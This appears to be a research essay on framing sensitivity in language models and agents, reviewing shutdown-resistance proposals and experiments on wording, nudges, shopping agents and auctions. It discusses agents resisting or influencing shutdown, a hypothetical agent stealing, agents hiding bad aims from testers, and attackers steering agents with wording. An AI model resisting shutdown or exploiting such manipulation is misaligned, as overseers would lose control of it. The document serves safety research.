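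All of this extends a general claim about incoherence to framing. AI Impacts doesn't discuss framing, and no one seems to have published a defense of the view that framing sensitivity itself makes AI safer. The closest thing to a detailed proposal is Thornley's plan to use incomplete preferences to keep agents from resisting shutdown, and it doesn't mention framing either.

### Thornley's shutdown proposal

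In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for a way to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

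Complete preferences are part of the reason an agent may try to influence when it shuts down. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips could have either a short working life or a long one. If its preferences are complete, it either prefers one life, and so has a reason to influence its shutdown, or values the two exactly equally. But if it values them equally, one more paperclip in the long life would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and one more in the short life would give it a reason to seek shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley calls this exact equality a knife edge and says developers will rarely achieve it.

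Thornley proposes that developers train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Between two short lives, or two long ones, the agent prefers the one with more paperclips. Between a short life and a long one it has no preference, however many paperclips either contains, which for Thornley means it would choose between them at random. No utility function can represent these preferences. If S is a short life and L⁺ is an improved version of a long life L, the function would need u(S) = u(L) and u(S) = u(L⁺), but also u(L⁺) > u(L). *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes a related condition, that preferences about shutdown and preferences about everything else shouldn't depend on each other.

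Thornley argues that such an agent won't resist shutdown, even at random, if resisting means giving up something, such as the one paperclip in his example. He says that an agent in the real world never chooses between a certain short life and a certain long one. Each length remains possible whatever it does, and its actions only change the probabilities. He argues that an agent with no preference between the lengths won't give up anything to make one of them more likely, just as a customer who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream they get won't bribe the shop to rig the wheel that picks it.

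| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Total paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Total paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent always allows shutdown, even though its developers never wanted it to care about paperclips.

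Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They reduced the reward whenever an agent kept choosing the same length, and prevented it from remembering its earlier choices. In an updated version of the paper, two small language models learned to take the longer option about half the time. The team then gave the models a different kind of problem. In one case, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. It can use some of its time to change these chances to 30% and 70%, which lowers both scores by one but raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5.

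Training reduced the average probability that a model would pay to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the first version of the study, which used a smaller Llama model, the rate at which the model influenced a human overseer fell from 91% to 47%. The training only partly carried over to a new kind of choice. A powerful agent that interfered with its shutdown a quarter of the time would still be very dangerous.

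Thornley accepts that his agents could be reckless, since they don't count an increased risk of shutdown against an action. In one example, an agent can earn $1 for its user honestly or steal $2. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, and early shutdown would forfeit a later $100. The agent steals anyway, because stealing yields $2 rather than $1 if shutdown comes early and $102 rather than $101 if it comes late. Thornley answers that its overseers can then shut it down and retrain it to avoid crime. An agent might also build a robot in advance that would resist shutdown on its behalf if the agent later received good news. He expects such schemes to be too expensive in most cases, or easy to spot.

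Thorstad objects that a useful agent should sometimes extend its working life, because it could do more good with the extra time. An agent that picks at random between a shorter and a longer working life will miss half of these opportunities, however valuable they are. He also doubts that developers need to accept this loss, because an agent that cares about human preferences should take an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous.

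Wentworth and Lorell doubt that the gaps in an agent's preferences would last. They wrote out their pizza argument in response to Thornley's proposal, because an agent that completes its preferences may come to care when it shuts down. Thornley again replies that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan. Petersen also rejects the pizza argument in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

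### Why a designed gap is not a framing effect

Even if Thornley's proposal works, it doesn't show that framing sensitivity makes agents safer. His agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, however they are described. A framing-sensitive agent has a strict preference under each description, and these preferences conflict. If shutdown is described as "abandoning the task", the agent will give up something to resist it, which the preference gap in Thornley's proposal should prevent. A reply in the online discussion *What's hard about the shutdown problem* points out that an agent of Thornley's kind already strictly disprefers every act of resistance.

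Engineers decide where to put a designed gap, and they can check that it is still there by improving one of the options and seeing whether the agent still chooses at random. Framing effects occur where nobody planned them, and an attacker may be the first to discover one and can then trigger it with a message. Wording might also shift the odds in a choice that a gap leaves open, making an agent pick the longer life 60% of the time instead of 50%. That would matter less because, as Cullen and colleagues note, Thornley's argument requires only some real randomness in the choice, not particular proportions.

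Thornley's agent doesn't get its safety from being divided, either. Its preferences are complete in the choices it would face in the real world, and it can give up a small gain now for a larger one later. It also has to be able to stick to a plan to avoid money pumps, whereas the safeguard view depends on framing-sensitive agents being bad at sticking to plans.

His proposal even depends on a degree of description invariance. Overseers might refer to shutdown as "a pause", "the end of the session" or "termination". If an agent is neutral about "termination" but would give something up to avoid "losing its remaining runtime", anyone can restore its resistance to shutdown by using the second phrase. The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used seven wording templates for its training prompts, and the prompts that tested for random choice had the same format but involved new kinds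 of task. Success on those prompts shows that the trait carries over to new tasks. To show that it also persists under rewording, a test would have to describe the same shutdown choice in many ways.

### How the two views answer each other

Even without Thornley's support, a defender of the safeguard view can still argue that divided agents are bad at carrying out long plans. An attacker who persuades such an agent with one phrase may lose its cooperation when the next message describes the task differently.

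However, this protection works only while the wording varies, and an attacker has good reason to keep it fixed. Someone who writes all of an agent's instructions can keep it in one frame throughout, and can start a thousand copies from the same prompt. An agent may also fix its own frame by writing "the aim is to avoid losing access" in its notes, which it then rereads at every later step. In the twenty-step example, a frame set at the start and never changed would raise the chance that the agent favours the plan at all twenty steps from 12% to 90%. Varied wording also gives little protection against harmful acts that take only one step, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

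Defenders of the safeguard view have a better reply on testing. An invariant agent would pursue a bad aim as reliably as a good one, and could hide that aim consistently through thousands of tests. An agent whose preferences depend on wording might give itself away when a tester happened to use a wording that changed them. If one wording in ten did so, twenty tests with randomly chosen wordings would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of revealing the inconsistency. But developers benefit only if they test many wordings, and once they found the problem they would presumably want to fix it rather than leave it in place as a safeguard.

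The protection may also be temporary. According to AI Impacts, an agent will make itself coherent only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make the problem a priority, is motivated by the prospect of loss to become coherent, and can alter its own preferences. More capable agents are more likely to detect and alter their own inconsistencies, so framing sensitivity might disappear from the very agents whose plans people have most reason to fear.

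How much weight each view deserves depends on two factual questions. The first is how easily wording can steer agents into choices that harm them or the people they work for. The danger from outside influence is modest if wording changes only choices that were nearly balanced, but serious if a stranger can use it to reverse an agent's firm preferences.

Description invariance doesn't necessarily give a system coherent goals. A calculator gives the same answer to "6 × 7" and "six times seven" without pursuing anything. If developers can make an agent respond the same way regardless of wording without making it more goal-directed, they lose little of the protection that framing sensitivity offers. But if invariance also makes the agent more goal-directed, it will be harder to manipulate and better at pursuing whatever aims it has, including bad ones.

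## Do more capable models respond less to wording?

Early language models showed framing effects much as people do. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave classic psychology problems to GPT-3, released in 2020, and its choices changed with the frame. The same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that human-like errors on trick questions became more common as models grew larger, then mostly disappeared in later chat models. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) recount both findings in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. If framing effects followed the same course, they would largely disappear on their own, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts for frames that are easy to translate into one another.

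Later experiments only partly support the idea that more capable models respond less to wording. Models trained to reason at length usually vary less with presentation than models that answer at once, but two strong reasoning models still changed about a third of their advice when the wording changed. A small difference between a model's answers to two wordings can also have several causes, and not all of them would keep the difference small on a new problem.

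### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues found a clear divide between the two kinds of model. They gave three pairs of prospects to 360 people in the United States and to 20 models. Seven of these were leading models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and seven were finished open models. The other six were training snapshots of one open family, Olmo 3, so the 20 were far from independent.

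| Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each model answered 324 versions of these questions, ten times per version. The versions differed in the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. In some versions, a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs replaced the stated probabilities.

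Among the leading models, the reasoning models chose much as an agent that maximises expected payoff would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Changing the order of the options, or replacing gains with losses, had little effect on the reasoning models' choices but a large effect on those of the conversational models.

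The gain-loss result needs a closer look, because of how Ge and colleagues measured it. Write p(gain) for the share of runs in which a model picks option A when the outcomes are gains, and p(loss) for the share when they are losses. Then

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

By this formula, a model that picks A in 80% of runs under gains gets full marks if it picks A in only 20% of runs under losses. Description invariance requires the same share under both wordings only when they describe the same outcomes, and the prospects listed in the appendix don't: one has an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and the other an 80% chance of losing it. An agent that maximises expected payoff should switch from the gamble to the sure option, because the gamble wins 4,000 on average in the first version and loses 4,000 on average in the second, against a sure gain or loss of 3,500.

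For the pair with the sure 3,500, the formula gives these scores:

| Agent | Gambles when outcomes are gains | Gambles when outcomes are losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Cautious over gains, bold over losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The formula gives the highest score to an agent that avoids risk over gains and takes risks over losses, the pattern that prospect theory uses to explain the disease problem. An agent that always takes the sure amount scores zero, although it may satisfy description invariance perfectly. Ge and colleagues were surprised that gain-loss framing seemed to affect people less than it affected conversational models. The formula may partly explain this, because people chose almost at random between stated losses, and a 50–50 split under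 losses keeps the score at 0.5 or above.

Chandramouli and Gernand cite this study as evidence that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. It is better evidence that reasoning models choose by calculating expected payoffs, for both gains and losses, which is a finding about attitudes to risk rather than description invariance.

The order results don't have this problem, because swapping options A and B changes neither option. The reasoning models chose almost the same way in either order, while the conversational models often didn't. Three pairs of prospects are a small sample, but the reasoning models do come closer to invariance when the order changes.

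### Gaps when only the wording changes

In their own experiment, Chandramouli and Gernand describe the same outcomes both as gains and as losses in every scenario. Each scenario puts 600 units at risk. The safe option saves a third of them for certain, and the gamble saves either all or none. The units are people in a disease outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. In the outbreak scenario, the safe option is described either as 200 people being saved for certain or as 400 people dying for certain.

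Six models made 11,519 choices, each in a fresh conversation. In most runs, the model could open at most two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table gives the framing gap in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
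| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, every model had a large gap, and in four of the six it was larger than the 50 points among Tversky and Kahneman's students. These weren't the strongest models available in November 2026, and all of them answered without extended reasoning, which Chandramouli and Gernand switched off in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Still, all six can subtract 400 from 600, so a model that can translate one frame into the other evidently doesn't always do so.

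Part of the gap may come from models reading "200" as "at least 200", an interpretation that DeKay's complete descriptions ruled out in people. Paraphrases that kept the same numbers and frame also changed the no-card gap, by between 7 and 50 points depending on the model. A test that uses one scenario in one wording could therefore make the same model look either badly biased or nearly invariant.

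Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. Among decisions made after opening at most one card, the students chose the safe option 19 points more often under gain wording. But the students saw each topic in only one wording, and the gain-worded topics always came first, so this figure mixes the effect of wording with those of topic and order. We can't tell from it whether the models are more or less sensitive to wording than people are.

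*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, the study in which about a third of recommendations changed, included newer models and reasoning models. Its questions come from 240 situations in health, finance, education and careers, and law, and the models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. In one situation, a user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that it will not. These probabilities are exact complements, so the study tests description invariance in a way that Ge and colleagues' gains and losses don't.

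| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed directly between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Almost all the changes (98%) were to or from "uncertain", so the wording mostly affected whether a model gave a definite answer. That is milder than a reversal, but it matters to a user who will go ahead only after a clear yes. In a follow-up with three of the models, runs with different wordings disagreed 34% of the time, compared with 7% for two runs of the same prompt.

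GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in Ge and colleagues' steady group, but here it changed a third of its recommendations. But Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, changed the fewest. The ranking may also be unstable. In the follow-up, which used more conversational questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed only 14% of its recommendations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 32%.

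A likely reason the two studies differ is that Ge and colleagues' prospects have a best answer that a model can calculate. The startup question gives a probability but not how much the user stands to win or lose, so a model can't calculate an expected payoff. Some changes in a model's answer may also be defensible if it took the wording as evidence about the user.

### What canonicalisation achieved

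*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* also compares two remedies. One is canonicalisation, which here replaced both the gain and loss statements with a single sentence giving both probabilities. The other is an instruction, placed before the question, to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the outcome was stated positively or negatively.

| Condition | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
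| Conversational prompt, no remedy | 34.2% |
| Instruction to ignore the phrasing | 22.8% |
| Canonicalisation | 6.7% |

Canonicalisation works because it turns both statements into the same sentence, which makes the gain and loss prompts identical. The remaining 6.7% is about what random variation alone would produce. The result confirms that engineers can make responses invariant from outside the model wherever a program can find and convert the relevant statement. It doesn't show that the model itself can identify the two statements as equivalent.

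The instruction is a better test of the model, and two-thirds of the effect remained with it. The answer format may have made the task unnecessarily hard. It put the recommendation first and the explanation last, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had to give its recommendation before it could write down the second probability.

### Steady choices and shifting probabilities

A small framing gap may mean that wording has little influence on a model, or that one option is so attractive that no wording will change the choice. These two cases are easier to tell apart in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the safe choice. Suppose that gain wording adds 1 to the log-odds and loss wording subtracts 1. If the model is otherwise evenly balanced, it picks the safe option 73% of the time under gain wording and 27% under loss wording, a gap of 46 points.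 If the safe option starts with log-odds of 5, the figures are 99.8% and 98.2%, a gap of less than 2 points, although wording shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

Something like this happened when Chandramouli and Gernand let their models read the cards. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, for example by giving it side effects or a later start. Across all versions of the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 30 points without cards to 8 points with up to four. But they estimated that loss wording lowered the log-odds of a safe choice by 2.1 in both conditions. The cards gave the model more reason to choose the safe option without making it less sensitive to the wording.

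The cards could have reduced the gap in other ways too. They describe outcomes both as kept and as lost, so the model has less translating to do itself. Runs with cards also took two steps instead of one, and that change in format may have had its own effect. In two models, the gap grew when the limit rose from two cards to four, which is evidence against the idea that more information steadily reduces framing effects.

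Jev, a model from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each option along with its choice, which makes the hidden influence visible. TypeSafe built it for fast decisions that other software can act on directly, so testing it doesn't show how the most capable models behave. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) gave Jev the classic framing problem and an edited version, 1,000 times each.

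| | Chose the sure option, gain wording | Chose the sure option, loss wording | Change in the gamble's probability under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 100% | 97% | +34 points |
| Edited problem | 100% | 100% | −11 points |

Jev almost always chooses the same option under both wordings, but the probabilities it gives the options shift. On the original problem, the probability it gave the sure option fell from roughly 95% under gain wording to roughly 60% under loss wording. On the edited problem, loss wording made the gamble less likely, the reverse of the human pattern. Developers who retest only the original problem would miss that reversal.

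Such shifts have practical effects even when the preferred option stays the same. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. A drop from 83% to 77% would therefore send the customer to a person. If a model doesn't report probabilities, a tester can still detect these shifts by making the sure option gradually worse until the model picks each option about half the time, and then changing the wording.

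### Size and reasoning within a family

Models from different companies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what makes one less sensitive to wording than another, so comparisons within a family are more useful. Ge and colleagues tested three pairs of models, each with a conversational model and a reasoning model of the same family and size: Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 30 billion. In each pair, the reasoning model came much closer to maximising expected payoff.

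Size mattered less once a model had learned to reason. On prospects with stated probabilities, the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Olmo 3 behaved almost identically. The developers made the smaller conversational model by further training an early version of the smaller reasoning model. After the first stage of that further training, the model was already less decisive and less predictable than the version it started from. Training for conversation may therefore remove some of the consistency that training for reasoning produced, though this evidence comes from a single model family and the measure concerns expected payoffs rather than wording.

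The few wording tests that compare models of different sizes have mixed results. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4o-mini had a gap of 60 points without cards and 66 with up to four cards, while GPT-4o had gaps of 41 and 6. But GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, had a gap of 62 points without cards, so newer models don't always respond less to wording.

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* tests three model families in two sizes each. The models answered 19 science and mathematics problems in several versions, including paraphrases, versions with the facts reordered, and versions set in a classroom or a business. Each solution received a score between −1 and 1 for how closely its text resembled a reference solution. A solution counts as stable if rewriting the problem changed the score by less than 0.05.

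| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Stable responses, smaller and larger model | Average change in score, smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 (70 and 405) | 50.7% and 67.1% | 0.086 and 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (30 and 235) | 79.6% and 69.7% | 0.049 and 0.072 |
| gpt-oss (20 and 120) | 27.0% and 64.5% | 0.211 and 0.143 |

The paper concludes that larger models are more fragile, but its results are mixed. The larger model gave more stable responses in two of the three families, but its score also changed more on average in two of the three. Neither measure is ideal. A solution with a wrong number can resemble the reference text almost as closely as a correct one, and each model attempted each version only once, so random variation counts as instability.

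In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that reasoning before answering has a clearer effect than model size on sensitivity to wording. They asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which everyone chooses A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies unless enough others also choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs when the prompt stated outright that choosing A means survival. They chose B in 68.8% of runs when it stated instead that B-voters will die if more than half choose A, and that everyone will survive if more than half choose B.

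| | B chosen, first wording | B chosen, second wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without visible reasoning | 5.4% | 81.1% | 75.7 points |
| With visible reasoning | 0.3% | 25.4% | 25.1 points |

The difference was a third as large with reasoning, but 25 points is still a lot. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models that reasoned may have differed from the others in other ways. The wordings also aren't quite equivalent, since the one that favours B omits that A is safe and what happens in a tie. A voter who wants to save others also has to guess how those people will vote, and may reasonably expect a different wording to change their votes.

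Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, is more sceptical about reasoning. He gave five models a choice between a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option, all with the same expected value. In one scenario, a team is either level or 15 points behind with two minutes left. The models played safe in 89% of runs when level and chose the all-out attack in 86% when behind. A team that is 15 points down has good reason to gamble, so the two versions differ in more than wording, and the result doesn't violate description invariance.

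Payne built the options in his military scenarios to have equal expected value, so calculating it couldn't settle the choice. OpenAI's o3 worked out the expected values in about 85% of its answers, but on average it still took more risk when its side was losing. In one answer, it correctly noted that all three options were worth the same, then picked a risky response to lost territory because it would deter further incursions. Claude Sonnet 4 also took more risk when its side was losing, and switching on its extended thinking made little difference.

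### Recognising, calculating or remembering

A model's framing gap could be smaller for any of three reasons. The model might recognise that two descriptions refer to the same option. It might calculate expected values and follow them. Or it might have seen the disease problem in its training data, along with the explanation that a rational person answers both versions alike. Only recognising equivalence would protect a model against every redescription it can translate.

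A model can choose consistently across wordings without recognising that they describe the same problem, if it uses the linear valuation that Tversky and Kahneman described. If a programme saves S of 600 people on average, then 600 − S die on average. The programme with the highest S also has the lowest 600 − S, so a model that always follows the average picks the same programme under both wordings. But in the disease problem both programmes save 200 people on average, so the calculation ends in a tie and the wording can still affect the choice. A model that breaks every tie in favour of certainty would also show no gap between the wordings, again without recognising that they are equivalent.

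A model that has read about the disease problem may give the consistent answer that textbooks recommend, or it may reproduce the inconsistent answers that people gave. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, most of the gap that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still showed with cards came from the outbreak described in deaths, the scenario closest to the disease problem. They chose the safe option there in 73% and 66% of runs, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Either familiarity or the blunt statement that 400 people will die might explain this, and the experiment can't separate the two.

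A different test of Jev shows that a perfect score on a famous problem may be weak evidence that a model can solve other versions of it. The conjunction problem asks whether it is more probable that a person has a certain job, or that the person has that job and also belongs to an activist group. The job alone must be at least as probable. Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times, but got an edited version wrong all 500 times. On 30 further versions, 54% of its responses were wrong. Imperatrice and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove Jev had memorised the original.

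Some experimental designs can tell the three explanations apart, because each explanation predicts a different set of results:

| Test | Model that recognises equivalence | Model that only follows expected value | Model that only remembers the famous problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topic, same outcomes redescribed, options equal on average | No gap | Gap possible | Gap possible |
| New topic, same outcomes redescribed, one option better on average | No gap | No gap | Gap possible |
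| Nothing to calculate, such as beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat" | No gap | Gap possible | Gap possible |
| Disease problem with the sure option cut to 100 saved (500 dead) | Same choice under both wordings | Gambles under both wordings | Answers as if the number were still 200 |

Changing the numbers or the topic, as Ge and colleagues and Payne did, partly guards against models answering from memory, but it doesn't show whether they recognise equivalent descriptions or only calculate payoffs. In Ge and colleagues' prospects, one option always has a higher expected payoff, so a model that only calculates would do as well as one that recognises equivalence. Payne's options are equal, so calculation doesn't favour either one, but his scenarios don't redescribe the same outcomes. GPT-4o and o3 were indifferent every time in his purely mathematical versions, but that doesn't show recognition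 either. In its worked answers, o3 treats the value of gains and losses as linear, which makes indifference the correct result.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* comes closest to a test with nothing to calculate. In it, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their advice about as often as a small conversational model. Together with Ge and colleagues' results, this suggests that much of reasoning models' steadiness across wordings comes from calculation. They probably recognise simple equivalences when they look for them, but these experiments don't show that they routinely look.

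Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak and storm scenarios would suit a better test, because they describe the same outcomes in different words and their options are equal on average. Adding complete descriptions would rule out the "at least" reading. An experimenter could then run the same model with reasoning on and off, and check whether its written reasoning restates deaths as survivors before it chooses. Gemini 2.5 Flash would be convenient to start with, because its gap between gain and loss wordings has already been measured with reasoning off. The newest general-purpose models named in these gain-loss experiments are GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers had released stronger models by the end of 2026, so the test would need to include those too.

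## Can wording steer AI agents into losses?

Language models often change their advice when the wording changes, but the exploitation argument depends on whether they lose anything as a result. Since 2025, researchers have varied what AI agents read while the agents shop, bid and trade, and small changes to a page or message have greatly altered many of their choices. Most of these changes added a new claim about an option, though, and an agent that believes every claim a seller makes can still satisfy description invariance.

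### Shopping agents

In the largest test, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models in a simulated online shop called OneStopMarket, as reported in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They opened two product pages in separate browser tabs and told an agent to add the better product to the cart. Before the agent read the pages, software could insert a line under a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!", or make the two prices equal.

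In the basic version, the paired products came from the same category, with ratings within 10 points on a 100-point scale and prices within 50%. Thirty people also made 50 of these choices each. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. "Equal" marks a version in which the two products had the same rating and price. A negative figure under "viewed first" means the agent favoured the product it viewed second.

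| | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line | Added line, equal | Viewed first | Viewed first, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – | 4.0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | 16.7 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 | 13.4 | −4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −9.2 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 | −2.0 | −47.4 |
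| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 | −10.0 | −39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 92.7 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are often three to ten times as susceptible as people. That comparison includes the effects of ratings and prices, but most users would want an agent with no other instructions to prefer a cheaper or better-rated product. The added lines alone had a median effect of 8.8 points across the 17 models in the basic version, slightly below the human figure, which eight models exceeded. The lines had much more influence when ratings and prices were equal, but nobody tested people on that version.

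Some agents could still cost their users money. Adding a line changed Claude Sonnet 4's choices more than lowering the price did, so a seller could offset a higher price with one sentence.

### Added claims and equivalent descriptions

Each of the ten lines in the experiment does more than redescribe a product. Some cite an authority, such as the review site Wirecutter, and others say that 50,000 customers have bought the product or that it is a limited edition. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes what the buyer receives, and "Final sale" means the buyer can't return the product. An agent that believes such a line has a reason to change its choice.

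If the line is false, the agent has been gullible, because it trusted a sentence the seller could have written. Canonicalisation wouldn't help, since a false claim stays false in any standard form. The agent would have to check the claim or discount its source. Agents already seem able to discount a source when told to. Telling them that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of expert endorsements, as one would expect if they had been treating the endorsements as evidence.

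Tab order is a cleaner test, because swapping the tabs changes neither product. In the basic version, order had a statistically significant effect on only four of the 17 models, and the median effect, ignoring direction, was 10 points. With equal ratings and prices, it affected 13 models and the median rose to 27 points. The order effect is therefore evidence against description invariance, unlike the effect of the added lines, and it is largest when the agent has few other reasons to prefer one product. Choosing between two similar products by their position usually does the user little harm, but GPT-4.1 Nano took the product it viewed first almost every time, even when the other was cheaper or better rated.

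### Nudges that pay, and the effect of reasoning

Responding strongly to presentation can even benefit an agent. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had models play a game in which they chose one of several baskets of prizes. A table hid the baskets' contents, and models lost two points for each cell they uncovered. In half the games, the model could accept a default basket, which was the one with the most prizes, ignoring how much each prize was worth.

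Without the default, people earned about 161 points and GPT-4o Mini earned about 143. Random play would have earned 150, but GPT-4o Mini spent too many points uncovering cells. With the default, people earned about 175. GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku each earned 179.54, so all four probably accepted the default every time. Their "hypersensitivity" helped them because the default was a good one, but a malicious designer could have chosen a bad one.

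A later paper from the project, Cherep (2026), *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, reports that models respond to nudges far more than people do, whether the nudges lead to better or worse payoffs. Asking the models to think step by step didn't reliably help. Recent reasoning models came closer to human sensitivity in some configurations, but they did so inconsistently and used a lot of compute.

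Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, suggest why the results on reasoning are mixed. They had 3,600 agents each buy six products in a simulated grocery shop. The agents were built on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some agents found a product already selected, and others saw a social-influence message. With reasoning set to high rather than off, agents followed the preselected default less but the social message more.

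Preselecting a product doesn't change the product, although a shopper might take it as a recommendation. Social influence, by contrast, adds information about other people. More reasoning may therefore help an agent ignore presentation while making it rely more on claims it hasn't checked. The weaker response to defaults appeared mainly in the companies' flagship models, and the stronger response to social influence mainly in their smaller ones.

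### Gain and loss wording in auctions

Auctions let researchers measure mistakes in money. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays, the best strategy is to bid one's true value, whatever the others do. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with three bidders, each of which valued the item at between $0 and $49. They used four older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B) that still made enough errors to study.

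| Prompt or format | Average bid minus true value |
|---|---|
| Standard rules | −$2.67 |
| Outcomes worded as gains | −$2.51 |
| Outcomes worded as losses | −$3.44 |
| Explanation that the bid decides whether one wins, not the price | −$1.53 |
| Outline of what happens after a winning and a losing bid | −$1.13 |
| Rising price, with a choice to stay or leave at each step | −$0.50 |

Gain and loss wording had small effects that differed between models, and neither effect on the size of the errors was statistically significant. The loss version also gave bidders a starting sum, so it wasn't a pure redescription, but the best bid stayed the same. The two explanations helped much more, though a perfect reasoner wouldn't have needed them because both follow from the rules already in the prompt. These models evidently respond more to restatements that make the problem easier to work out than to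 gain or loss wording.

Bidding too low costs money only when the highest rival bid falls between the bidder's bid and its value. Suppose the two rivals bid truthfully and the agent always bids δ dollars too low. The highest rival bid lands in that gap in about δ/49 of auctions, and the agent then misses a profit of δ/2 on average, so its expected loss is roughly

δ/49 × δ/2 = δ²/98.

Bidding $2.67 too low costs an agent about 7 cents per auction, and bidding $3.44 too low costs about 12 cents, out of the roughly $4 a truthful bidder can expect to make. Real errors vary from bid to bid, which makes the losses larger, but a developer watching profits could easily miss a five-cent difference.

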